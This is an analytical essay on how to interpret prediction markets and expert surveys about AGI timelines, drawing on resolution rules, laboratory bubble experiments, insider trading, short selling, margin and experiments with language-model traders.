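Metaculus's question about the first general AI system requires one system to pass a list of tests. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects, with no subject below 75%. It must also solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark on its first attempt, and demonstrate general robotic skills.

Outsiders can check each item, but the results may not match a system's general ability. A system that did every desk job in the world would fail if it could not control a robot, so the forecast is partly about robotics. A system could also pass every test and still be a poor employee. Old tests fall out of use too. In early 2025, most of the best models had no published score on either MMLU or APPS, so a model could meet those two requirements without anyone noticing.

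LEAP's definition, which covers nearly all non-physical work, is closer to what most people mean by AGI. But no one plans to measure whether AI meets it occupation by occupation. A majority of LEAP's own panelists will decide the answer, so the panelists are predicting their panel's opinion.

This is less circular than Hirota and Sunder's short-horizon market, because future panelists will be able to see what AI can do. They may still disagree about it, or apply the definition loosely. The institute's summary of the survey has a footnote with a different definition, in which AI outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th-percentile professional in the main text, and it has no cost limit. The institute also planned its monthly surveys only through 2028, while the question runs to 2100, so it is unclear who would vote in 2060.

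A dispute in late 2025 showed how much a vote can hide. LEAP had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030) as the best match for what happened. The institute reported the average predictions as probabilities, including 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress.

Critics objected that even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs and household robots that could make coffee. They also said that panelists who expected less had no other option, which made "slow" a catch-all. One of the report's authors replied that asking for the best match covered such cases and that the panel could understand this, but agreed that the summary should mention the wording. The author added that some respondents thought the slow scenario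 had already arrived, which suggests that people read the same description very differently.

The more serious objection was that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose it and a 70% chance that no one will. Both could reasonably answer 30%, but the first expects a split panel, while the second expects a clear outcome but doesn't know which one. In early December, the institute revised the report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

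The revision fixed the description, but it can't recover probabilities that respondents were never asked for. LEAP's AGI question avoids this fault because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree, though the resulting forecast is still about a vote.

The third way to settle the question is by announcement, as in the Polymarket contract on OpenAI. This contract passes the check better than LEAP's question does because an announcement is easy to verify and the deadline is near. But of the three ways, an announcement is the least direct evidence of the capability. OpenAI could announce AGI for publicity before most experts agreed, or build a system that met LEAP's definition without calling it AGI.

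Contracts between companies can affect that choice. Around the start of 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly had an agreement under which Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, defined as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company with such a contract has reasons to announce AGI earlier or later that have little to do with what its models can do.

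Prices from early 2025 fit this concern. Kalshi's prices implied a 24% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year, and Polymarket's implied 27%. Manifold's implied a 14% chance that any company would actually achieve AGI that year. The sites had different traders and only Manifold used play money, so the difference in wording may not explain the whole gap. But someone who read Polymarket's 27% as the chance of AGI arriving would have had a figure nearly twice as high as Manifold's.

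### When the measurable thing is the wrong thing

The obvious objection to preferring measurable questions is that they may measure the wrong thing. A question about a test score is easy to settle because the score leaves out most of what makes AGI important, so a market that prices the score accurately may provide little information about AGI.

A seemingly technical choice of settlement rule can decide whether the same forecast looks overconfident. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 published studies and let 97 researchers trade on the results beforehand. Each contract paid out if the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The rule was very clear, and the contracts settled within a year. The average final price implied that 75% would succeed, and 61% did. But if success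 means that the old and new data together show a significant effect, 78% succeeded, and the traders look well calibrated. With 18 studies, neither gap is firm evidence about the traders' skill.

Vaguer wording would not have solved the problem. It would have left the traders guessing how someone would later define success, on top of guessing the results. With a clear rule, a reader can separate the two uncertainties:

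chance of the ability = (chance the test is passed × chance of the ability if it is) + (chance it is not passed × chance of the ability if it is not)

Suppose a market gives a 60% chance that a model will pass a demanding benchmark by 2028. A reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model that passes would also have the broader ability, and a 10% chance that the ability will exist by then if no model passes. The reader's estimate for the ability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. If hype pushes the market up to 80%, the estimate rises to 42%. The 20-point error in the price adds only 8 points to the estimate because the reader didn't treat passing the benchmark as equivalent to having the ability.

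The 50% and the 10% are the reader's own judgments, which no market corrects, and they may be the hardest part of the forecast. But people can debate them openly, using past cases in which models passed a test and then did or did not prove useful at the work the test was meant to represent. The price of a loosely worded AGI contract reflects the same judgments, but each trader makes them separately and nobody can see them.

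## Checking who is trading and what they have learned

Nobody can see the private judgments behind the price of an AGI contract, so it helps to know who is making them. In laboratory markets, the most useful thing to know about traders is whether they are experienced, meaning that they have traded in the same kind of market before, not that they have worked in finance.

### A minority of experienced traders

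Bubbles shrink when the same people repeat the same market, as the large 2024 replication confirmed. Outside the laboratory, though, experienced traders trade alongside newcomers. *Bubbles and Experience* (Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore, 2005) tested how this mix affects prices. In each of ten sessions, six students traded an asset that paid 0 or 20 cents in each of ten periods, so its expected value fell from $1 to 10 cents. After the group had gone through this market three times, the experimenters replaced two or four of the six with people who had spent the past hour doing crosswords in another room.

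When Dufwenberg and colleagues described the design at an economics conference, about thirty people guessed the result, and all but four expected bubbles with either mixture of newcomers and veterans. Bubbles mostly did not form. In eight of the ten sessions, prices followed the fundamental value more closely in the fourth market than in the first. The fit in the fourth market was not significantly worse than in the third, even when newcomers outnumbered veterans four to two.

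When the fourth market included two veterans, they earned an average of $9.10, compared with $6.97 for the newcomers. A veteran made the first offer in every session, and many veterans said afterward that they had tried to exploit the newcomers. This resembles the self-correction that defenders of markets describe.

In three sessions, however, prices in both the third and fourth markets bore almost no relation to value, so repetition had taught those groups little. The veterans also knew exactly how many newcomers were coming and when, which nobody knows on a public exchange.

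### When the market changes

Experience does much less to prevent bubbles once the market changes. In *Thar She Blows*, Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) let groups trade until prices settled at the fundamental value, then gave them much more cash and made the dividends more uncertain, and the bubble came back. Groups that repeated these conditions still produced an occasional bubble in their third market.

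Shachat and Wang (2014), in *Are You Experienced?*, used the same method with experienced traders. Eighteen groups of nine first traded in the same 15-period market three times, some in a single sitting and others once a week. The experimenters then drew players for six new groups from the seven highest earners in each original group. The new groups traded a different asset, whose dividends varied more. Their total cash was nearly twice the total value of the shares, up from half in the earlier markets.

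All six new groups had bubbles. The table gives the average gap between price and value as a percentage of the average value. The measure is very similar to RAD but gives more weight to periods with more trading.

| | First market | Second market | Third market | New asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three markets in one sitting | 52 | 39 | 31 | 74 |
| One market a week | 54 | 32 | 22 | 48 |

People who had learned in one sitting priced the new asset worse than they had priced the old one as beginners. Weekly traders kept more of what they had learned, but with three groups of each kind this is weak evidence. No beginners traded the new asset for comparison, so experience may still have helped somewhat. In a later version, Shachat and Wang note that the bubbles may also have arisen because players no longer knew how experienced everyone around them was, or because leaving out the poorest performers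 makes bubbles more likely. The second possibility is a reason to doubt that a market of proven winners will price things well.

*Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* (Kopányi-Peuker and Weber, 2018) reports an experiment in which repeating the same market did not eliminate bubbles. Groups of six traded an asset with a constant value of 125 in three rounds. They knew that each round would last between 25 and 40 periods but not exactly when it would end. Nine of the groups read in their instructions that the experimenters would buy every share back for 125, yet they paid average prices of 583, 540 and 500 in the three rounds. By the strict standard of an average price at least twice the value, all nine had a bubble in the first round and six still had one in the third.

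Kopányi-Peuker and Weber attribute the contrast with earlier work to the unknown end date, the longer rounds or both. Cash may also have contributed, because each trader started with 5,500 units of it and shares worth only 375. Repetition did not help in their forecasting-only version either. In both versions bubbles started earlier in later rounds, so participants may have learned, in part, to expect a bubble.

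Payment rules can also sustain bubbles. Schoenberg and Haruvy describe a 2000 experiment by James and Isaac in which bubbles persisted among experienced traders who received a bonus only if they earned more than the average. A trader who is behind near the end has a reason to overpay for a risky asset, since only a lucky dividend can put them ahead.

Just seeing a winner's account can push prices up. In *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets*, Schoenberg and Haruvy (2010) showed each trader one other account after every period, either the best performer's or the worst performer's. Traders' pay did not depend on rank. Shares were worth 192 on average, but the average price was 304 in the seven markets that saw the best performer and 191 in the seven that saw the worst. All the traders were first-timers, so the experiment does not show whether experienced traders would react the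 same way. It is still a reason for caution about prices on a platform that advertises its biggest winners.

These results fit together if experience mainly teaches people what others will pay in one particular market. Dufwenberg's veterans had just traded three times in the same market, with the same asset and the same amount of cash, when the newcomers joined. Changing the asset and the cash made much of that knowledge out of date. Persistent uncertainty also seems to slow learning. In the markets described earlier, where a participant managed the firm that paid the dividends, Kimbrough and Jaworski (2014) found that experience reduced bubbles less than in previous experiments. It also helped less when news about dividends arrived continuously rather than once a period.

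### Newcomers and the money they bring

In Dufwenberg's experiment, newcomers joined only once. A later paper, also called *Bubbles and Experience*, replaced one-third or two-thirds of the traders in every repetition, and bubbles had not shrunk significantly by the third market. A steady inflow of newcomers seems to keep a market from settling, as Dufwenberg's veterans had before any newcomers joined.

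New traders also bring cash. In *Double Bubbles In Assets Markets With Multiple Generations*, Deck, Porter and Smith (2014) had three generations of six people trade the same shares over 25 periods. The second generation joined in period 6 while the first was still trading, and the third joined in period 16. Each new generation brought no shares and a total of 19,800 cents. When the second generation joined, all the shares together were worth 8,640 cents.

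Prices jumped when new traders entered and fell when old ones left with their money. This produced two separate bubbles in three of the four sessions. In the fourth, prices followed the same pattern but stayed below fundamental value during the first rise and fall. Traders mispriced the asset even though the screen showed its fundamental value in every round.

Deck and colleagues also asked people who were waiting to trade, or had finished, to predict the next price. Those who had not yet traded relied on the last price and ignored the fundamental value. Those who had traded used both, which fits the idea that experience changes what people expect others to pay. But the experiment cannot separate the effects of the newcomers' inexperience and their cash, because they brought both into the market at once, as newcomers to a real exchange usually do.

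### Financial professionals

Most of these experiments used students. Weitzel, Huber and colleagues (2020) ran 116 markets for *Bubbles and Financial Professionals*, with 412 professionals, mostly from trading and fund management, and 502 students. Some markets started with plentiful cash or received more over time, conditions known to encourage bubbles. Others had little cash or allowed short selling.

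Under conditions that encourage bubbles, they formed in a quarter of the professionals' markets. Under the other conditions, none formed. Students overpriced the shares more than professionals did. When four professionals and four students traded together and everyone knew the mix, prices were about as accurate as in markets with only professionals.

Scores on a test of cognitive skills did not explain the professionals' advantage, which Weitzel and colleagues think probably came from experience in real markets. They chose a design with dividends and interest payments because it resembles what professionals know. Contracts on AI benchmarks are less familiar to a fund manager, so the advantage may not carry over. Even in finance, professionals have not always had this advantage. Weitzel and colleagues cite evidence that institutional investors began selling technology stocks at the peak in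 March 2000, while individuals kept buying into the crash. But they also cite a study of employees who packaged and sold mortgage investments before 2007, many of whom increased their own exposure to housing during the boom.

### Experience with AI questions

Experience helps a trader when it is with a particular kind of question, under rules and conditions that have stayed roughly the same. Kalshi's weekly "best AI" contracts come closest to this. They settle repeatedly by the same ranking, so a regular trader can learn how the ranking behaves and how other people price it. But the Asterisk essayist thought these contracts were too short-term to be useful.

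Questions about METR's time horizon are a reasonable compromise. A forecaster who has watched several resolve will have learned that the measure stays flat and then jumps, and can apply that to the next one. Nobody has seen an AGI question resolve yes. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel have long records, but mostly on other subjects.

In late November 2026, holders of Kalshi's P versus NP contract had just seen AI settle one famous open problem. That was real information, but they could learn only a little from one case. A breakthrough also changes the market in much the way that Hussam, Porter and Smith deliberately did in their experiments, since it makes the outcome harder to judge and can attract new money. Traders who could judge the contract well at 5 cents could not necessarily do so at 50 cents.

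Newcomers can quickly outweigh existing traders in a small market. By June 2026, less than $80,000 had changed hands in the Polymarket contract on OpenAI announcing AGI, so forty people with $2,000 each could have brought in more than that. A reader who can look up the trading history should check how much of a price rise came from accounts that had never held a contract of that type, and whether longer-standing accounts were selling to them. New accounts are only a rough sign of inexperience, because one person can open several.

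### Insiders

Some newcomers are better informed than other traders. According to the literature review in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), Bossaerts and colleagues found in 2024 that informed traders were a small minority in the prediction markets they studied. Markets with informed traders forecast better than markets without them. This doesn't prove that informed traders caused the better forecasts, since they may prefer questions that are easier to research. But in laboratory studies cited by Weitzel and colleagues, even a small fraction of insiders could bring prices close to the true value, which supports a causal reading.

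But much private knowledge never reaches the price. Page and Siemroth's 2021 analysis of 664 experimental markets, also in Galanis's review, found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. Traders who know about bubbles don't automatically correct them either. In a 1993 experiment that Dufwenberg and colleagues describe, some participants had read the original 1988 bubble study, and bubbles still formed except in a market that allowed short selling.

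For AI questions, how much an insider improves the forecast depends on what settles the contract. An employee of an AI company may know next week's announcement, so an insider could move the price of the Polymarket contract about OpenAI close to the right answer, though perhaps only days before everyone else found out. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about AGI in 2035. Employees may know of unpublished results that outsiders would want to see, but they may also share their company's optimism, as the mortgage employees shared the optimism about housing.

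The way a site pools forecasts also determines whether an insider's knowledge counts. If Alpöge had forecast "this month" on Metaculus just before he announced the Riemann proof, the median would hardly have moved, because a few forecasters have little effect on a median, whether they are enthusiasts or insiders.

The cost of insiders falls on the people who trade with them. Suppose the fair price of a contract is 50 cents on public information, and someone offers to sell Yes at 55. If one buyer in ten is an insider who knows that the event will happen, the seller gains 5 cents on each of the other nine sales, 45 cents in all, and loses 45 cents on the insider. The seller breaks even. At any lower price the seller loses money, so 55 is the lowest sensible offer. In general:

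lowest break-even price for Yes = 50 + 50 × share of insiders among buyers

If two in ten buyers know that the event will happen, the offer has to rise to 60 cents. Similarly, nobody would bid more than 40 cents if two in ten sellers knew that it would not happen. An ordinary trader would then pay 10 cents more than the contract is worth to buy it, or get 10 cents less to sell it, and might reasonably stay away. As ordinary traders leave, insiders make up a larger share of those who remain, which further widens the gap between bid and offer. Eventually insiders have few people left to trade with, and the price may not reflect what they know.

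Insiders can make a price more accurate on the day they trade but less informative for the rest of the year, because fewer outsiders do research when they expect to lose money to insiders. It is uncertain which effect is larger for AI contracts. The damage is probably greatest where a company's own staff decide the outcome and smallest where an outside body such as METR produces the result, although METR's staff could also trade on what they know.

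### AI systems as traders

Software now does some of the trading. In May 2026, the retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. If such agents are less prone to bubbles than people, wider use of them could make prices steadier.

Early bubble experiments with language models as traders were encouraging. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put 20 copies of the same model into a 30-period market for an asset with a constant value of 14. They ran three markets for each of six models, and 19 markets with people for comparison. Taking the square root of their squared errors gives a typical gap between price and value of about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 5 for GPT-3.5, and 21 for the average price in the human markets.

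Not every model kept prices near the asset's value. Grok-2 produced a bubble and crash, GPT-3.5 a price that kept climbing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro a price well below the value. When Henning and colleagues mixed all six models in one market, two of three runs stayed near the value and the third had a smaller bubble than people usually produce. All six models are now old. This classic experiment was probably also in their training data, so their good results may reflect familiarity with it more than an ability to keep prices steady in an unfamiliar market.

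Galanis tested whether AI traders can combine what each of them knows, a skill closer to what AI timeline markets need. Three AI traders each received part of the information about a yes-or-no question and traded a contract that paid 1 or 0. Together they had enough information to know the answer, so a good market would price the correct side near 1. The median market did so in the two easier versions. In a harder version the median price of the correct side was 0.73, and in the hardest it was 0.5, no better than chance. The hardest version resembles a puzzle in which people can see everyone's face except their own and must work out from the others' behavior whether their own is dirty. Solving it takes several layers of reasoning about what others know, and most people manage no more than two.

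Stronger models helped only in part. In April 2026, Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They pooled information more often than the earlier models in the three easier versions but failed just as often in the hardest. In that version their prices tended to stay near 0.5, whereas the earlier models had often been confidently wrong. A price near 0.5 is less misleading because it shows that the traders have not worked out the answer. Galanis also gave the earlier models a summary of which factors had helped in 1,772 previous markets, and their prices did not improve. Repeated trading helps people, but the written summary was a poor substitute for it.

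AI models have lost money trading in live markets. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade real contracts from January 12 to March 9, 2026. On Kalshi, where the models chose among 29 series of markets on subjects from the weather to AI model rankings, all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where they started four weeks later and could search for their own markets, the average loss was 1.1%. More research was not associated with better results.

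A model that forecasts as well as the market can still lose money, because it pays fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, and these models could trade every 15 to 45 minutes. But the losses do show that in early 2026 the models could not find enough mispriced contracts to cover their costs. Stronger models have since overtaken the ones Zhang and colleagues tested, so the figures are a poor guide to how AI traders would do today.

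For people who use prices as forecasts, the bigger concern may be that AI traders resemble one another. Henning and colleagues found that the models' trading strategies varied less than people's. If a thousand customers connect their accounts to the same model, and that model has learned from optimistic articles about AI, the market gets one opinion backed by a thousand people's money.

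## Checking whether doubters can bet against the price

A market full of optimists can still produce a sensible price if people who disagree can trade against them. On a stock market, acting on a view is harder for doubters than for optimists. Anyone who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it, but someone who thinks it is too expensive and doesn't own it has to sell short, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and hoping to buy it back at a lower price before returning it.

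### Why optimists set the price

Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when short selling is difficult, the most optimistic traders set the price. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an AI company reaches some milestone by next year. Ann thinks the chance is 20%, Ben 40% and Cara 60%, so the ticket is worth $20 to Ann, $40 to Ben and $60 to Cara. There is only one ticket, so Cara has to outbid Ben and pays between $40 and $60. The price would be the same if Ann thought the milestone was impossible.

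If Ann can sell short, she borrows Cara's ticket and sells it. The only buyer left is Ben, who will pay no more than $40, so the price falls to $40 or less.

Without short selling, more disagreement can also raise the price. If Ann's estimate drops to 0% and Cara's rises to 80%, the average estimate is still 40%, but Cara might now pay as much as $80. Opinions about AI timelines differ at least this much.

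José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong showed in 2003 that the price can exceed even the most optimistic trader's own valuation. In their model, traders trust their own reading of the news too much, so the most optimistic trader keeps changing. Suppose Cara values the ticket at $60 but sees an even chance that Ben will be more excited next month and pay $80 for it. The ticket is then worth $70 to her today, halfway between $60 and $80. The extra $10 is the value of being able to resell it.

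Other theorists doubt that prices become inflated when skeptics cannot bet against them. In a 1987 model by Diamond and Verrecchia, traders know that some bad news is missing from the price and bid less to allow for it. Prices are then right on average, although they reflect bad news slowly.

Evidence from real stock markets mostly supports Miller. *Margin Trading Bans in Experimental Asset Markets* (Füllbrunn and Neugebauer, 2012) lists ten studies that linked short-selling restrictions to higher prices and three that found little or no effect. But governments often restrict short selling during a crisis, as many did with bank shares in 2008, so the effect of the rule is hard to separate from that of the crisis. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing only the rule.

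### Short selling in the laboratory

In 1993, King, Smith, Williams and Van Boening added short selling to the 1988 bubble design, but the bubbles were no smaller, possibly because of the short-selling rules. *Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets* (Ackert, Charupat and colleagues, 2002) points out that each trader could sell only two borrowed shares. Traders who had not returned a share by the end paid a penalty of half its starting value. To avoid this, short sellers had to buy shares back late in the market, which may have supported the price when it would otherwise have fallen.

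In a later experiment, reported in *The Effect of Short Selling on Bubbles and Crashes*, Haruvy and Noussair (2006) found that loosening limits on short selling lowered prices but did not make them follow the asset's fundamental value. In some markets, prices fell well below that value. The researchers concluded that prices depend on how many shares traders can sell short and how much cash they have to buy with, regardless of what the asset is worth.

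Ackert and colleagues tested the effects of short selling and of the source of traders' money. They ran 13 markets with seven to nine students each, and every market had two kinds of share. Both paid an average dividend of 72 cents in each of 12 periods, so both were worth $8.64 at the start. The ordinary share always paid between 50 cents and $1.20 per period. The other was like a lottery ticket, with a 4% chance of paying $18 each period and nothing otherwise.

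In four markets, traders received $100 that they had to return at the end. In five, they received $40 to keep. In the last four, they received $40 to keep and could also sell short up to five shares of each kind. The table shows how far prices were above or below fundamental value on average, as a percentage of the value in each period.

| | Ordinary share | Lottery share |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed money, no short selling | +114% | +169% |
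| Own money, no short selling | +85% | +67% |
| Own money, short selling | +5% | −24% |

The lottery share was the more overpriced of the two only when traders used borrowed money. Ackert and colleagues expected people to be more careful with money they could keep. The $100 loan also made a small chance of a large payout more attractive, because a trader who finished with less than $100 earned nothing but did not have to repay the shortfall.

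However, the traders with loans also had more cash, at $100 each compared with $40 for the others. Each trader's shares were worth $34.56, so the ratio of cash to share value was about 2.9 with loans and 1.2 without. Extra cash enlarges bubbles even when nobody has to pay it back, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the difference between the two conditions came from borrowing.

Short selling did not make individual trades more sensible either. With short selling allowed, 45% of trades in the ordinary share were at prices outside the range of dividends it could still pay, about the same as in the markets with borrowed money (48%). But 27% of trades were now below the lowest possible total dividend, compared with about 4% before. The average price looked right partly because prices that were too low offset prices that were too high.

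### Buying with borrowed money

Füllbrunn and Neugebauer ran the cleanest test of the two rules. They recruited 279 students for 31 markets of nine traders each, using the standard 15-period design. Some markets allowed margin buying (buying with borrowed money), some allowed short selling, some allowed both and some allowed neither. Traders had to have enough cash or shares to cover what they owed. If the price moved too far against them, the computer began closing their positions automatically (a margin call).

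The table gives results for traders in their first market. Relative deviation (RD) measures average overpricing, and relative absolute deviation (RAD) measures errors in both directions.

| Allowed | RD | RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Margin buying and short selling | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Margin buying only | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Short selling only | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0.23 | 0.40 |

Banning margin buying cut overpricing by 44 to 50 percentage points. Banning short selling raised it by 16 to 22 points, but the increase was statistically significant only on some measures. Short selling was too weak to offset margin buying when traders could do both.

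A price rise helps margin buyers and hurts short sellers. Margin buyers borrow against their shares, so when the price goes up they can borrow more and buy again. Short sellers have to pay more to buy back the shares they borrowed. If a margin call follows, the computer buys shares to close the position, which pushes the price up further. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer connect the margin buying to the 1920s boom, when brokers' loans to investors grew about four and a half times from the end of 1924. After the crash, half of that credit disappeared within six weeks.

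Short selling deserves only moderate trust, as the RAD column shows. In markets without margin buying, it reduced average overpricing from 0.23 to 0.07 but total error only from 0.40 to 0.36. When the same traders repeated the market, total error was higher with short selling (0.28) than without it (0.20). Prices were lower with short selling, but often too low.

### Why the experiments disagree

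Most of the disagreement makes sense if short selling mainly increases the number of shares for sale, as Haruvy and Noussair argued. King and colleagues allowed two borrowed shares per trader, which added little. Ackert and colleagues allowed up to 45 borrowed shares of each kind in a market of nine traders, when only 18 existed. With that many extra shares and modest cash, the price can fall below the fundamental value as easily as to it.

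The treatment of bankrupt short sellers may also explain why prices fell so far in Haruvy and Noussair's markets. According to Füllbrunn and Neugebauer, some traders went bankrupt in every session, and the shares they had borrowed stayed in the market. The experimenters paid the dividends on those shares, which permanently increased supply. In Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's own markets, the computer bought the shares back, and average prices did not fall below value.

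Short selling may work better when some traders know more than the rest. The 1993 market described earlier, in which short selling prevented a bubble, included people who had read the research on bubbles. In *The Impact of an Insider and Short-selling on Bubble Formation*, Chmura, Bai and Bauder combined short selling with one trader who knew in advance which dividends the share would pay. Bubbles were smaller and shorter than in ordinary markets, and prices ended slightly above value, not far below it. But none of their markets had short selling without an insider, so they had to compare their results with Haruvy and Noussair's, and the insider's contribution is uncertain.

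Even doubters who can bet against the price may choose not to. In a 2003 model by Abreu and Brunnermeier, traders who know that an asset is overpriced still buy it, because they expect the price to keep rising for a while and plan to sell before the crash.

### Buying "No"

A dated contract removes most of the obstacles that short sellers face. Ann thinks the milestone has a 20% chance, less than the market price implies, so she buys No. She doesn't have to borrow anything, and she can't lose more than she paid. Because she has paid in full, no margin call can force her to sell when the price rises.

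Optimists also don't compete for a limited number of tickets, because each new trade can create more shares. If each of the three buys one share, the price settles at about 40 cents, and Ann's opinion now counts as much as Cara's. Above 40 cents, Ben would join Ann in buying No, and below 40 he would join Cara in buying Yes.

The closest laboratory equivalent is Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's market with short selling but no margin buying, which had the lowest overpricing of the four markets. This is good evidence that a well-traded contract in the middle of the price range will not stay far too high for long. It is weaker evidence that the price will be accurate, since total error in those markets was still about a third of the asset's average value.

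### Cheap contracts on unlikely events

Doubters have much less to gain when the contract is cheap. If the price of Yes is p and the true chance is q, No costs 1 − p and is worth 1 − q on average, so:

expected return on No = (p − q) ÷ (1 − p)

If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents and its true chance is 40%, a doubter who bets against it earns an average return of 50%. At a price of 5 cents and a true chance of 1%, the contract costs five times what it is worth, but the doubter earns an average of only 4 cents on a stake of 95, or about 4%. Fees reduce this return, and the annual return is smaller still if the contract takes years to settle.

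The market on Anthropic's first stock-market valuation shows how wide the range can be. In early November 2026, Polymarket listed Yes on a valuation of $2.00 to $2.25 trillion at 11.1 cents and No at 96.8 cents. A trader who thought the chance was 1% could expect to gain only 2.2 cents by buying No. A trader certain that the valuation would not reach $2.5 trillion could earn only 0.2 cents on a 99.8-cent stake. At prices like these, doubters have little reason to bet against an unlikely outcome, even when it is priced several times too high.

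A cheap Yes contract on a distant AI breakthrough resembles Ackert's lottery share. If the true chance is 4%, the $1 payout is 25 times what the contract is worth, just as the share's $18 dividend was 25 times the average. Ackert and colleagues mention that Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, suspected that the appeal of a small chance at a large payout had raised the prices of internet companies in the 1990s.

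But the experiment doesn't show that people always overpay for lotteries. When traders used their own money and could sell short, which is roughly the situation on an ordinary event contract, they priced the lottery share too low. A share bought in the first period also had twelve chances to pay $18, with a 39% probability of paying at least once, while a 4-cent contract has only one chance. And short sellers in the laboratory didn't have to stake 96 cents to win 4, as doubters of a 4-cent contract do. That small reward for doubters is therefore a better reason to distrust cheap AI contracts than the laboratory results on lotteries.

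A low-priced contract can also be underpriced, as Mowshowitz thought Kalshi's P versus NP contract was before the Riemann proof. A price of 3% on an AI milestone is reasonable evidence that traders think it is unlikely, but poor evidence that the chance is 3% rather than 1% or 6%.

### Play money, pooled forecasts and shares

Users can buy No as easily on Manifold as on Kalshi, but Manifold's play money is unlikely to attract a doubter who would need a week of research to find out that a price is wrong.

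On Metaculus, doubters can disagree without finding a trading partner, and they can't be outspent. But the median limits a lone doubter's influence as much as a lone enthusiast's. If Ann alone finds conclusive evidence against the milestone and lowers her forecast from 20% to zero, the median doesn't move.

Survey wording can shut out doubters. The LEAP scenario question offered no option below "slow" progress, so the most doubtful panelists were somewhat like traders who can buy but not sell.

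Shares are the hardest to bet against, because a doubter has to find someone willing to lend them and faces unlimited losses if the price keeps rising. For a private AI company, there may be no shares to borrow.

### Leverage on prediction platforms

Early in 2026, Kalshi (2026) told its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), that all its products were fully collateralized event contracts, meaning traders paid the full amount upfront. The exchanges have since moved toward leverage, which lets traders take positions larger than the money they put down.

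Polymarket offers perpetual futures with up to 20 times leverage to traders outside the US, according to CoinGape's *Polymarket Launches Perpetual Futures Trading With Up to 20x Leverage* (2026). A perpetual future tracks an asset's price and has no end date. At 20 times leverage, a $50 deposit controls a $1,000 position, so a trader loses the whole deposit if the price moves 5% the wrong way. The futures cover cryptocurrencies, shares, share indices and commodities, and by November Polymarket's menu also had a section for companies not yet public.

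BanklessTimes reported in June that Kalshi had received CFTC approval for a Bitcoin perpetual future (*Kalshi Launches First U.S.-Regulated Bitcoin Perpetuals*, 2026). By November, Kalshi was preparing similar futures on individual shares, according to Srinivasan's *Kalshi Klear to accept US Treasuries as initial margin* (2026).

These futures don't change the rules for a contract on AGI, but they can affect the prices that people treat as judgments of AI companies. They let doubters bet against a company without borrowing its shares. They also give optimists the same leverage, and Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's results suggest that this could matter more. Average overpricing was 0.51 when traders could both buy on margin and sell short, compared with 0.07 when they could only sell short. A future on a listed company is probably less prone to overpricing than the laboratory asset, because traders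 can compare it with the share price. A future on a private company has no such comparison, so enthusiasm could push its price up further.

Leverage may also become available for event contracts. According to *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds* (Hoffman, 2026), Kalshi asked the CFTC in September to let it extend margin loans, except for bets on sports, culture or whether someone will mention a particular word. *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the request covers a few large traders, who would post less than the full amount on some contracts. The excluded categories don't obviously cover contracts on AI milestones.

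Margin would help doubters more than optimists on low-priced contracts. For the contract priced at 5 cents with a true chance of 1%, a doubter pays 95 cents for No and expects to gain 4 cents, a return of about 4%. If the doubter could put down 20 cents and borrow the rest, the expected return would rise to 20%, before interest on the loan. The buyer of Yes pays only 5 cents and has little need to borrow. In the laboratory, by contrast, margin mostly gave optimists more money.

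A sudden jump in price is dangerous for doubters who bet with borrowed money. When the P versus NP contract rose from 5 to 50 cents, a No share bought for 95 cents lost 45 cents, more than twice a 20-cent deposit. A doubter who had paid in full could have waited to see whether the price came back down. One who had borrowed would have had to add money or sell the No share, and selling pushes the price of Yes up further. Large trading firms can usually add money, but if several had made the same bet, their forced selling could turn a reasonable response to news into an overreaction.

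## Correcting a long-dated price for waiting costs and thin trading

A doubter who pays in full for No faces no margin calls, but can't use the money for anything else until the contract settles. If that happens next week, the wait costs almost nothing. If it happens in four years, the wait can cost more than the doubter stands to gain, so a price several times too high can stay where it is. This loss of accuracy in long-dated contracts is the long-horizon problem.

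### The waiting-cost band

Suppose a contract pays $1 if some AI breakthrough arrives within four years, the true chance is 5%, and traders can earn 4% a year from a safe investment such as government debt. That investment turns $1 into about $1.17 over four years (1.04^4). A No share will be worth 95 cents on average when the contract settles, so a doubter should pay at most 0.95 ÷ 1.17, or about 81 cents, for it today. Buying No at 81 cents is the same as selling Yes at 19. A Yes buyer with the same estimate should pay at most 0.05 ÷ 1.17, or about 4 cents.

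Yes can therefore trade anywhere from about 4 to 19 cents, and nobody who knows the true chance can earn more by correcting the price than by buying government debt. For a true chance q, a yearly return r available elsewhere and T years to go:

lowest stable price for Yes = q ÷ (1 + r)^T

highest stable price for Yes = 1 − (1 − q) ÷ (1 + r)^T

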